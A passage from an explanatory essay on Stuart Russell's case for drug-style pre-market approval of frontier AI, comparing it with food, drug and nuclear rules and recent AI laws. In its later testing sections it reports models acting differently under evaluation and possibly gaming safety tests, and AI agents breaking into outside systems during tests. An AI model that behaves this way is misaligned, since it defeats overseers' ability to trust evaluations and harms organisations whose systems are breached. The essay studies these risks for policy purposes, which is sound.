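# Stuart Russell's comparison of frontier AI with drug approval and food safety rules

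## What Russell has argued since 2023

Stuart Russell, a British-born computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that governments should treat the most capable AI systems as they treat medicines, aircraft and nuclear power plants, by requiring companies to show that their products are safe before selling them. Legislators ask for his advice because he has worked on AI for over 40 years, published one of the field's most authoritative textbooks in 1995 and founded a research centre on AI safety in 2016, as Bove recounts in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026).

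Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Pre-market approval bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it and approved it. New medicines are a familiar example. The maker runs clinical trials (planned tests in people) in phases of growing size and gives the results to the regulator.

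Any such rule places the burden of proof, meaning the duty to supply the evidence, on either the developer or the regulator. A product that nobody can show to be safe stays off the market if the developer bears this burden, but if the regulator bears it, the product can be sold until somebody shows that it is dangerous. The choice matters most when least is known about the product, and Russell thinks that nobody, including the developers, understands how today's models work inside.

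### The Senate hearing of July 2023

On 25 July 2023 Russell testified before the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI. He made the comparison with drugs and food in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, in reply to commentators who thought it impossible, or too late, to regulate AI.

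Russell disagreed strongly. He wrote that governments had regulated other risky technologies "(reasonably) successfully", and named four: nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches. Food safety experts had assured him that sandwiches are subject to far more rules than AI systems, including rules on ingredients, hygiene, storage and labelling. He saw the same principle in all four fields, that a product "must demonstrably meet specified safety criteria" before anyone may deploy or sell it. A safety criterion is a stated, checkable condition that a product must meet to count as safe enough. The provider has to show that the product meets the criteria, and Russell wrote "If that's not possible, so be it" about providers who cannot.

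Russell makes two different claims in this passage. The first, which he got second-hand, is that there are more rules for sandwiches than for AI. The second is that proof comes before sale in all four fields. These claims are separate because a product can be subject to hundreds of rules without needing approval. A legislator can use only the second claim to decide what to write into a bill.

But the remedy he proposed in July 2023 mostly works after release. He conceded that nobody could yet write a criterion that would identify only the systems that threaten human survival, so he proposed basic requirements instead. A system that behaved unacceptably, for example by copying itself or breaking into other computers, should be taken off the market at once, and its provider might also pay a fine. His executive summary asks for "basic safety requirements whose violation should result in removal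 from the market" and does not mention proof of safety before sale.

Russell left the sandwich line out of his spoken opening statement. He also did not compare AI with drugs or food in the two hours of questions that followed, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, mentioned medicines when he asked whether AI companies should have to report failures. Russell used other comparisons. He said that safe AI needs predictability as much as an aircraft's autopilot does. He also said that designers of nuclear reactors once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the figure later rose to a million years and, as he understood it, is now ten million. He compared developers who publish their models for anyone to download with a company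 that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets, which he said would share the blame for a customer's bomb whatever advice it had printed on the packet.

In his spoken remarks, Russell called for the forced recall of AI systems already on the market if they do anything from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons. He said it was "no excuse" that preventing such behaviour is too hard because language models have no notion of truth, as developers might object.

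Later in the hearing, Russell explained why he expected recall to work. The system would stay off the market until its maker could show that it would never break the rule again. A company that could not show this might go out of business, so every company would have a strong reason to find out how its systems work, or to redesign them until it did. The developer would bear the burden of proof under this scheme, but only after the first violation. Amodei made the plainest spoken case for tests before release. He likened AI models to cars and aeroplanes and wanted new ones to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before the public could use them.

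### Proof before release moves to the front

Seven weeks later, Russell repeated the sandwich comparison to a general audience at the CogX festival in London. As Taylor reported in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree* (2023), he asked his listeners whether they would board a plane that nobody had tested, and added, "Even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems." Much as in his written testimony, he used the plane to argue that testing should come before use, and the sandwich to show how little AI is regulated. He blamed the gap on technology companies, which had told governments for decades that regulation stifles innovation. He proposed immediate withdrawal and a fine of 10% of the developer's annual revenue, sanctions that would still apply after a system's release.

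Russell's emphasis changed on 6 December 2023, when he sent a paper to the Senate AI Forum for a session on "doomsday scenarios". In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he said he would concentrate on "one basic principle": developers should have to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before release, because that is how governments handle nuclear power, aviation and medicines. The paper does not repeat his earlier comparison with sandwiches.

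The two Senate papers share whole paragraphs, but the later executive summary replaces a line about removing violators from the market with one about the developer's duty to prove safety first. The later paper also says the developer must convince regulators, whereas the July principle had not said who would judge. Because "safe" alone was too vague a standard, Russell asked at a minimum for proofs that a system would not do certain plainly unacceptable things. A system that did them anyway would still be removed from the market.

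The December paper is much shorter than Russell's July testimony and refers senators to it for his other proposals, so its narrower focus does not mean he changed his mind. But when asked to condense his advice, he kept the requirement for proof of safety before release and left most of the rest to the testimony.

### Aircraft, medicines and very large birds

Russell said more about medicines in 2024. *AI Governance Day*, a report on an event held that year by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, quotes him on two parallels with AI. Aircraft need an airworthiness certificate before they can be sold, and medicines have to go through extensive clinical trials, in a field that "did not use to be safe". He granted that such standards are hard to apply to AI because the models are opaque. He also used nuclear power as a warning, saying that despite all the effort spent on safety,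 the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster in the Soviet Union wiped out the global nuclear industry. That overstates the damage, since many countries still run reactors, but his point matters to companies because a bad enough accident ruins even firms that are careful.

Russell repeated the sandwich shop comparison that August in a letter supporting SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety. He signed it with Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) credited the safety of aeroplanes and drugs to deliberate effort by industry and governments, and complained that there were fewer regulations on potentially catastrophic AI systems "than on sandwich shops or hairdressers".

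But the bill did not require pre-market approval. The four signatories presented this as an advantage, noting that companies would not need a license or government permission to train or release a model, and that the bill relied on each company's own assessment of risk. They called the bill the "bare minimum". So Russell, as a signatory, has used the comparison to support a far weaker rule than the one he uses it to argue for when he writes alone. A legislator can accept that AI has too few rules without accepting that it needs a regulator's approval.

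By January 2026 Russell was making the stronger demand again, in a webinar of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, of which he is president. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary with quotations, reports that he called for approval before deployment instead of fines after harm. He paraphrased AI companies as replying that they do not know how to comply with any requirement on risk, so governments are not allowed to impose one. He said that this argument "wouldn't go down too well" if the makers of medicines, aircraft, buildings or nuclear plants tried it.

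Russell then offered a thought experiment to describe "the situation that we're in." In it, the aviation industry has bred very large birds to carry passengers instead of building machines. When the regulator asks for safety standards, the companies answer that they cannot guarantee anything because they do not know how the birds work, and that the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. The companies also disclaim liability.

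Russell's bird comparison takes the argument further than his "so be it" in 2023. An aircraft maker whose plane fails a test can usually find and fix the fault, because engineers designed the parts and know what each is for, but a bird breeder cannot. Russell concluded that training "a giant black box with 10 trillion parameters" (the adjustable numbers inside a model) may not be a feasible way to build AI if it cannot support the guarantees that people need. On that reading, a strict approval rule might not just delay the next model by some months, but rule out the method companies use to build all of their models.

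He still supported remedies after the fact, and in the same session he argued at length for making AI companies liable for harm, as a drug company is for a harmful drug. His other example was Boeing's 737 Max. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, at a total cost that he put at about $80 billion. He blamed deregulation. The case also slightly weakens his argument for prior approval, because it shows that an approval step doesn't protect people if the company in effect approves itself. The 737 Max had its airworthiness certificate, but the regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing.

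Russell's other appearances in 2026 focused more on danger than on products. In February, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", Bove reported. He told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that one chief executive regarded a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. In September he returned to the aircraft comparison in a reply to Amodei's proposal to slow AI development down. He wrote that a new aircraft enters service only once it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, and if that takes more than a year, so be it; this wording is translated back from Ukrainian, from InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026). He had used "so be it" in 2023 to accept that some systems might never reach the market, whereas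 here he used it about delay, which is easier for a company to accept.

### Others who use the sandwich line

Others have also used the line. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted the Californian letter's version in *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open letter to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who opposed the bill. He cited it alongside the examples of the pharmaceutical, aviation and car industries, where companies routinely have to evaluate safety against set standards, and complained that Li had not engaged with it.

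Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a story based on the comparison in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* on 30 July 2026. He opens a sandwich shop in New York, and a health inspector finds 18 rats in the kitchen and forbids him to sell any sandwiches. Tegmark says he will instead release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds and an AI that can make bioweapons for terrorists, and the inspector has to admit that both are legal. Tegmark concluded that governments should treat AI companies as they treat drug companies and restaurants, and let them release nothing until it meets the standards. However, restaurants and drug companies are not really models of the same rule, because the inspector in his story checks the kitchen, while regulators examine and approve a drug itself before it can be sold.

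### The argument in four premises

Russell's statements, most of them from July 2023, contain all the steps of his argument, though he has not set them out as a list. His account of the danger has changed since then. In 2023 he told the senators that language models were only one piece of human-level AI and that the risk of extinction came from future systems. The models already on sale worried him for more immediate reasons, such as advice on making pathogens. By the summer of 2026 he was describing a point at which the time left before humans lose control of AI becomes shorter than the time needed to learn how to control it. He said in a podcast, which Gardels wrote up in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, that most of the people he talks to think that point has passed. He added that company heads themselves estimate a 10% to 50% chance of extinction if they succeed in building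 human-level AI.

Russell usually speaks of "AI systems" in general. The argument is stronger if it covers frontier AI alone, because accepting it does not then require believing that a spam filter is as dangerous as a nuclear reactor. The California bill he supported made a similar distinction, based on whether a model cost more than $100 million to train. The argument also assumes, though Russell does not say so, that similarly dangerous products deserve similar rules. Without this assumption, facts about aircraft and medicines would imply nothing about AI.

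1. Companies that make other risky products, such as medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, must show that these meet safety criteria before they may sell them.
2. Frontier AI is at least as dangerous as those products.
3. No law makes the same demand of the companies that develop frontier AI.
4. Difficulty in meeting the demand, even present impossibility, does not excuse a developer from it.

Therefore the developers of frontier AI should have to show that their models meet safety criteria before they release them.

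## What the law asks of drugs, sandwiches and frontier AI

Premise 1, that makers of other risky products must show those products are safe before selling them, is easiest to check for medicines. Suppose a company has a new tablet for high blood pressure. It tests the compound in cells and animals, then sends the results and a plan for testing the tablet in people to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates medicines and most food. The FDA has 30 days to block the plan, and an independent ethics board must approve it.

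Phase 1 of the clinical trials usually involves 20 to 100 people, mostly healthy volunteers, and shows what dose they can tolerate. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients with high blood pressure take the tablet so the company can see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. Phase 3 involves roughly 300 to 3,000 patients, who are assigned at random to get either the new tablet or a dummy pill or older medicine. Because the assignment is random, the tablet is the most likely explanation for any difference between the groups.

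The company then applies for approval. It must submit its results, including the bad ones, with details of how it will make the tablet and the exact wording of the label. FDA reviewers go through the data themselves, and inspectors may visit the factory. The agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six if the medicine promises a major improvement. If the reviewers are not convinced, they tell the company what is missing, and it cannot sell the tablet until it has satisfied them.

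The FDA continues to regulate a drug after approving it. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000, so the manufacturer must keep watching for problems and report serious, unexpected ones within 15 days. The FDA can then require more studies, add warnings to the label or withdraw its approval.

### Two disasters behind the drug laws

In 1937, it was legal in the US to sell a medicine without testing its safety. That year, the S.E. Massengill Company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a common drug for throat infections. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to apply drug-style approval to frontier AI, opens with this case. Massengill's laboratory had checked the elixir's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had checked whether it was poisonous. After doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, an American Medical Association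 laboratory found that it contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to recover the bottles, but more than 100 people died. The agency could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that they contained alcohol, which they did not.

Congress responded in 1938 with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

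The next disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. About 10,000 children were born with severe defects, many with shortened or missing limbs. In the US, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence and never cleared the drug. But doctors had already given samples to patients, and *Certified Safe* reports 17 affected births there. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review an application and required companies to show in clinical trials that a drug is effective as well as safe. It also ended approval by default, so companies now have to wait for the FDA to approve a drug.

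The 1938 law had already put the burden of proof on the company, but an overworked regulator could still let a dangerous drug through by doing nothing. Anyone who copies drug law for AI therefore has to decide who supplies the evidence and what happens if the regulator doesn't answer in time.

"Safe" also has a narrower meaning in drug law than in ordinary speech. The FDA approves a medicine if its benefits outweigh its risks for the use stated on the label. Many cancer drugs cause dangerous infections, and the agency accepts that risk in a treatment for a fatal tumour but would not in a headache pill. It even approved thalidomide, in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a blood cancer, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

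The FDA judges each drug for a particular use, and no single number exists that every drug has to reach. Russell's phrase "specified safety criteria" fits nuclear reactors, which have a maximum allowed accident rate, better than it fits medicines.

### A sandwich shop and its permits

The owner of a new sandwich shop deals mostly with the city or county health department. Rules vary, but most states base theirs on the FDA's model Food Code. Typically the owner submits a plan of the kitchen, an inspector visits before the opening, and the department issues a permit. Cold fillings must stay at or below 5°C, staff may not touch ready-to-eat food with bare hands, and a manager usually needs a food safety certificate. Inspectors return unannounced, often one to four times a year depending on how risky the food is, and can close the shop immediately if they find a serious hazard.

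The owner of a sandwich shop can invent a new sandwich in the morning and sell it at lunch without getting it approved, because the health department has already checked the kitchen and the people who work in it.

Since 1958, companies have needed the FDA's approval to put a new additive, such as a preservative, in food. They must show with reasonable certainty that the additive is harmless at the intended dose. This is stricter than drug law in one respect, because the FDA does not weigh the additive's benefits against its risks. But the law exempts substances that experts generally recognise as safe, and companies have long been able to decide for themselves that an ingredient qualifies, without telling the FDA. Much of what goes into a sandwich is therefore sold without approval.

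The number of rules is also a poor measure of how strict they are. The usual example is factories that make packaged meat sandwiches. The Department of Agriculture treats an open sandwich, with one slice of bread, as a meat product and inspects the factory every day. A sandwich with two slices falls to the FDA, which in the 2000s inspected such factories about once every five years, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The first factory would therefore get over a thousand times as many inspections as the second, though the ham and its risks are the same. Russell's experts were surely right about the number of rules, but that number doesn't reflect how often factories are inspected.

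In his July 2023 testimony, Russell called for licensing AI providers and registering their systems, and possibly large training runs. He used restaurants to make the modest point that this need not be a heavy burden. He said a restaurant needs about ten kinds of permit to open, plus compulsory training for every employee, yet about 50,000 new ones open in the US every year. He cited no source for these figures, but even if they were half as large, they would still show that a whole industry can operate under licensing.

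The FDA approves around 50 entirely new medicines in a typical year, a thousandth of the number of restaurant openings. Most of that gap is because inventing a drug is hard, but trials and review also cost far more than a kitchen inspection. The figures therefore don't show that an industry can cope with needing approval for every product.

Premise 1 holds for the products it names. New medicines need the FDA's approval, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies each type of aircraft, and a US nuclear plant needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The premise does not hold for sandwiches, Russell's fourth original example. The drug example supports a rule under which a regulator examines each model before release. The sandwich example supports licensing the developer and inspecting its work, then letting it release new models without further approval. A legislator might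 want both, as with medicines, where the FDA also inspects the factories. But a licensed developer can still build a dangerous model, just as a clean kitchen can produce a bad sandwich, so protecting people from the model itself requires examining each one before release.

### What a frontier developer must do in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further than any American law on frontier AI. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach this threshold. The developer must also test the model, including by attacking it to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce any risks found. It must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office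 can demand the model's technical documentation.

Most of the large Western developers have also signed a code of practice that describes these duties in detail. Signatories send the AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally by the day of release, and promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. This is the closest European rules come to making release depend on safety. However, the developer chooses the criteria, decides whether its own model meets them, and doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree.

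The Commission's main powers under the Act apply after a model is released. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict or recall a model. Russell's 2023 proposal would have made recall automatic after a violation, whereas the Commission can decide whether to order one.

California's Senate Bill No. 53 (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for catastrophic risk and respond to the results. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The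 incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Drug companies also have 15 days to report serious side effects. California's rules therefore resemble the monitoring of drugs after approval, but they don't require models to be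 approved first.

The law limits release in one indirect way. A large developer must write, implement and "comply with" its framework, so if it promises there not to release models above some level of risk, releasing one would break the law. But the company writes the promise itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that qualifies as a large developer.

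New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the bill's text, including the bar on deployment, with rules close to California's.

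New York did add a regulator, its Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. The department can write further rules and enforce them. According to a summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50, large developers will have to file disclosure statements with a new office there and pay towards its costs, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This is the closest American AI law comes to the way health departments regulate sandwich shops, because companies must register and a standing regulator supervises them, but the office does not license developers or approve their models.

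There is no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since accepted deadlines. By 31 December each should have formed a team to monitor the safety of its models, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet every deadline and still release a model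 that no auditor has examined.

### Approval without a law

The US government's actions in the summer of 2026 look much more like pre-market approval. On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations, and to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under this framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

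Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not think such a process "should become the long-term default".

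The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps add up to a licensing regime that is "voluntary" in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same view by late June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). They have a point, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic's models when OpenAI agreed to the government's request.

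An FDA reviewer works under a statute that sets out what a company must show and allows it to challenge a refusal in court. The AI framework, which the administration finalised in August, was still secret on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president, on behalf of 28 groups, to publish it. The legal basis is also weak. A contributor to the law and policy site Just Security argues that compulsory preclearance would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Under the order, the government tests a model's ability in one dangerous field, and developers do not have to prove that their models are safe.

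Companies still make most of these decisions themselves. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the delay in November while it worked on new protections, and that Amodei said he might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. A drug company in the same position would also have to persuade the FDA.

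China is a partial exception to premise 3. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public, and in practice they wait for its consent. This amounts to approval before release, with the burden of proof on the company. However, the assessment deals largely with what content a model may produce, including about politics, whereas Russell is worried about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

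Premise 3 still holds for those dangers in December 2026. The EU Act, the two state laws and the White House Accord all let a developer release a frontier model without first proving to a regulator that it is safe. A sandwich shop needs a permit before it sells its first sandwich, but neither the EU nor any US law requires a company to get one before releasing a frontier model. The broader complaint that AI is hardly regulated was fair in July 2023 but is now much weaker, because developers in Europe and California have to assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can recall a model.

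## Whether an AI model can be tested like a drug

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found that drug-style approval suits frontier AI poorly in several ways. A model is harder to define as a product than a pill, nobody knows all the harms it might cause, and those harms can spread to people who never used it. Several companies may also share in building and running one system. Carpenter and Ezell still thought that better tests and experience with other rules might make approval workable.

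*Certified Safe* makes a more hopeful case. Developers build their models in much the same stages, so a regulator would know where to place its checks. It would have few models to examine because few companies can afford to train one. Requiring approval would also make developers give the regulator information that only they have.

Whether an AI model can be tested like a drug matters most for premise 4, that a developer must show its model is safe even if doing so is difficult. If nobody can test a model well enough, requiring proof of safety amounts to banning the model.

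### A product with no stated use

The FDA judges a blood pressure tablet for a single use, whereas an AI model might write a wedding speech, repair a program and answer a question about viruses. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a developer cannot be responsible for reducing the risks of every deployment, because it cannot know them all in advance.

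Drug regulators also cannot review every use of a product, though the problem is milder for medicines than for AI models. Roughly one in five American prescriptions is for a use that the FDA never approved. The agency's review still gives those patients some protection, because a drug that damages the liver will do so whatever the doctor prescribes it for. Similarly, a regulator can choose a few disasters to test for without knowing all of a model's uses. For example, a model's ability to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus does not depend on its intended use, so testers can look for it before release.

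But the regulator could not weigh benefits against risks as the FDA does for drugs, because it would have to add up the benefits of thousands of unknown uses. The law on food additives, which ignores benefits, is a closer model. A legislator who accepts this objection can therefore still require approval before release, but the standard will be stricter than the one for drugs.

### A criterion that nobody can write

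Russell conceded another objection in July 2023, when he told the Senate that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit "just those systems" that threaten human survival. A ban on all large models would stop the dangerous ones but also many harmless ones.

He added that nobody could identify the earlier systems whose further development might lead to such a threat. A government also could not order companies to copy a standard safe design, as it can with nuclear reactors. He wrote that if the usual methods of training chatbots to behave were reactors, they would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". Even the basic requirements he proposed were "necessary but not sufficient", so a system could meet all of them and still do harm.

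Drug regulation began without a precise criterion too. The 1938 law left the FDA to decide what counted as evidence of safety, and the agency took until 1970 to define a well-controlled trial. Russell proposes starting with the harms. In February 2026, in NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". A month earlier, as Stellar Moments records, he had said that people might tolerate an AI system that impersonates a human once a month, but he suggested a limit of one chance in 100 million per year for human extinction.

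A government can set such numbers quickly, but someone then has to measure whether a model meets them. In 1937, tests on a few laboratory animals would have shown that Elixir Sulfanilamide was poisonous. No comparable test exists for whether a model would escape human control. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring this. She explains that developers publish their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. She also finds the companies' safety claims too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

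The lack of a criterion is therefore a serious problem for a rule about loss of control, Russell's greatest worry. It is a smaller problem for a rule about defined abilities, such as helping with weapons or breaking into computers, because testers at least know what to look for.

### Three hundred million years without an accident

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell reasoned that if people accept a one in ten million chance per year of a nuclear reactor meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. According to Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell wants developers to show, before release, that the risk of losing control is below a similar threshold.

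Clinical trials cannot supply that evidence. Suppose each trial independently has the same small chance *p* of causing a disaster. The chance of getting through *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls below 5% when *p* is greater than about 3/*n*, so *n* trials without a disaster show, with 95% confidence, only that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

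If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the company can say that the side effect occurs in fewer than about one patient in 1,000. To show that the yearly risk of a disaster is below one in 100 million, an AI developer would need 300 million years of operation without one.

Running 300 million copies of a model for one year would not supply those years of testing. The copies are identical, so they share the same flaws and would not count as independent trials. A failed trial would also be a real disaster of the kind the test was meant to prevent. The limit also has to cover all the copies together. If each had a yearly risk of exactly one in 100 million, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster among 300 million copies would be about 95% a year.

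AI models are also harder to test because some users search for inputs that make them fail. In his Senate testimony, Russell described his research group's study of programs that play the board game Go. The programs were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, yet an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. Ordinary games against strong opponents had not exposed the weakness.

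A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, whereas a tablet's chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

Nuclear engineers cannot wait 300 million years either. All the world's power reactors together have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of a reactor's parts. If a cooling pump and an independent backup pump each fail once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million. The method can go wrong, as it did at Fukushima in 2011, when the same earthquake cut off the plant's outside power and set off the tsunami that disabled nearly all of its backup generators. Engineers can use the method only because they know what the parts are and how they fail.

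Nobody can do this calculation for the parameters of a large AI model, so Russell wants guarantees that follow from a system's design. A mathematical proof that a program never does a certain thing covers every input, including those no tester thought of, so it avoids the problem of rare events.

### What developers can show now

Amodei warned senators at the July 2023 hearing that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy, and that a model's bad behaviours were hard to discover before many people used it. Three years later, his company's *Risk Report* argued in detail that catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) was unlikely. It expresses its main claims in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This wording may be honest, but a regulator could not compare it with a limit of one in 100 million.

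In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

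In the spring, METR had similarly thought that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that models which automate research posed very little catastrophic risk (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

METR's reviewers in October worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. FDA reviewers see the trial data and can refuse approval. An AI regulator with the same powers would learn more than METR did, but it would still lack a method for estimating the probability of catastrophe from what it learned.

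The comparison with clinical trials fails for the worst risks. The comparison with nuclear power still holds, but it supports a requirement that is harder to meet, because a developer would have to understand its model well enough to calculate the risk.

### Models that change, and harm before sale

A drug's molecule stays the same while the drug is on sale, but AI developers update their models often, and customers adapt them with further training. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can copy and alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

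Drug law has rules for products that change after approval. A manufacturer needs the FDA's agreement before making major changes to a drug's formula or production, and makers of medical devices that use AI can ask the agency to approve a plan for future updates in advance. A law on frontier AI could likewise require new tests after major changes but not after small ones. For models with published parameters, regulators would have to rely almost entirely on tests before release, including tests of what the model can do after somebody has removed its safeguards.

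The timing is harder to fix. A drug does most of its harm after patients start taking it, whereas an AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July and found the fourth, from January, only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

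*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a similar failure at OpenAI. In July, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, from an internal environment that was also supposed to be secure.

A check at the point of sale would have prevented none of this. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic judges that some kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through its own use of its models than through customers' use. But drug approval also starts before the point of sale. The FDA can block a trial before any volunteer takes the drug, and *Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator authorise the training of a large model before it begins. The objection is therefore a good reason to start supervision earlier rather than to give up on approval.

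### The price of waiting

The libertarian magazine Reason attacked the comparison in May 2023, two months before Russell's testimony. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Gary Marcus had endorsed a new AI agency at another Senate hearing that month. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* blames the FDA for the 12 to 15 years it takes a new drug to get from the laboratory to a patient. It argues that slow approvals kill more people than would die if the agency approved drugs quickly and later had to withdraw some. It also argues that nuclear regulators nearly destroyed the nuclear industry, which led to more deaths from air pollution.

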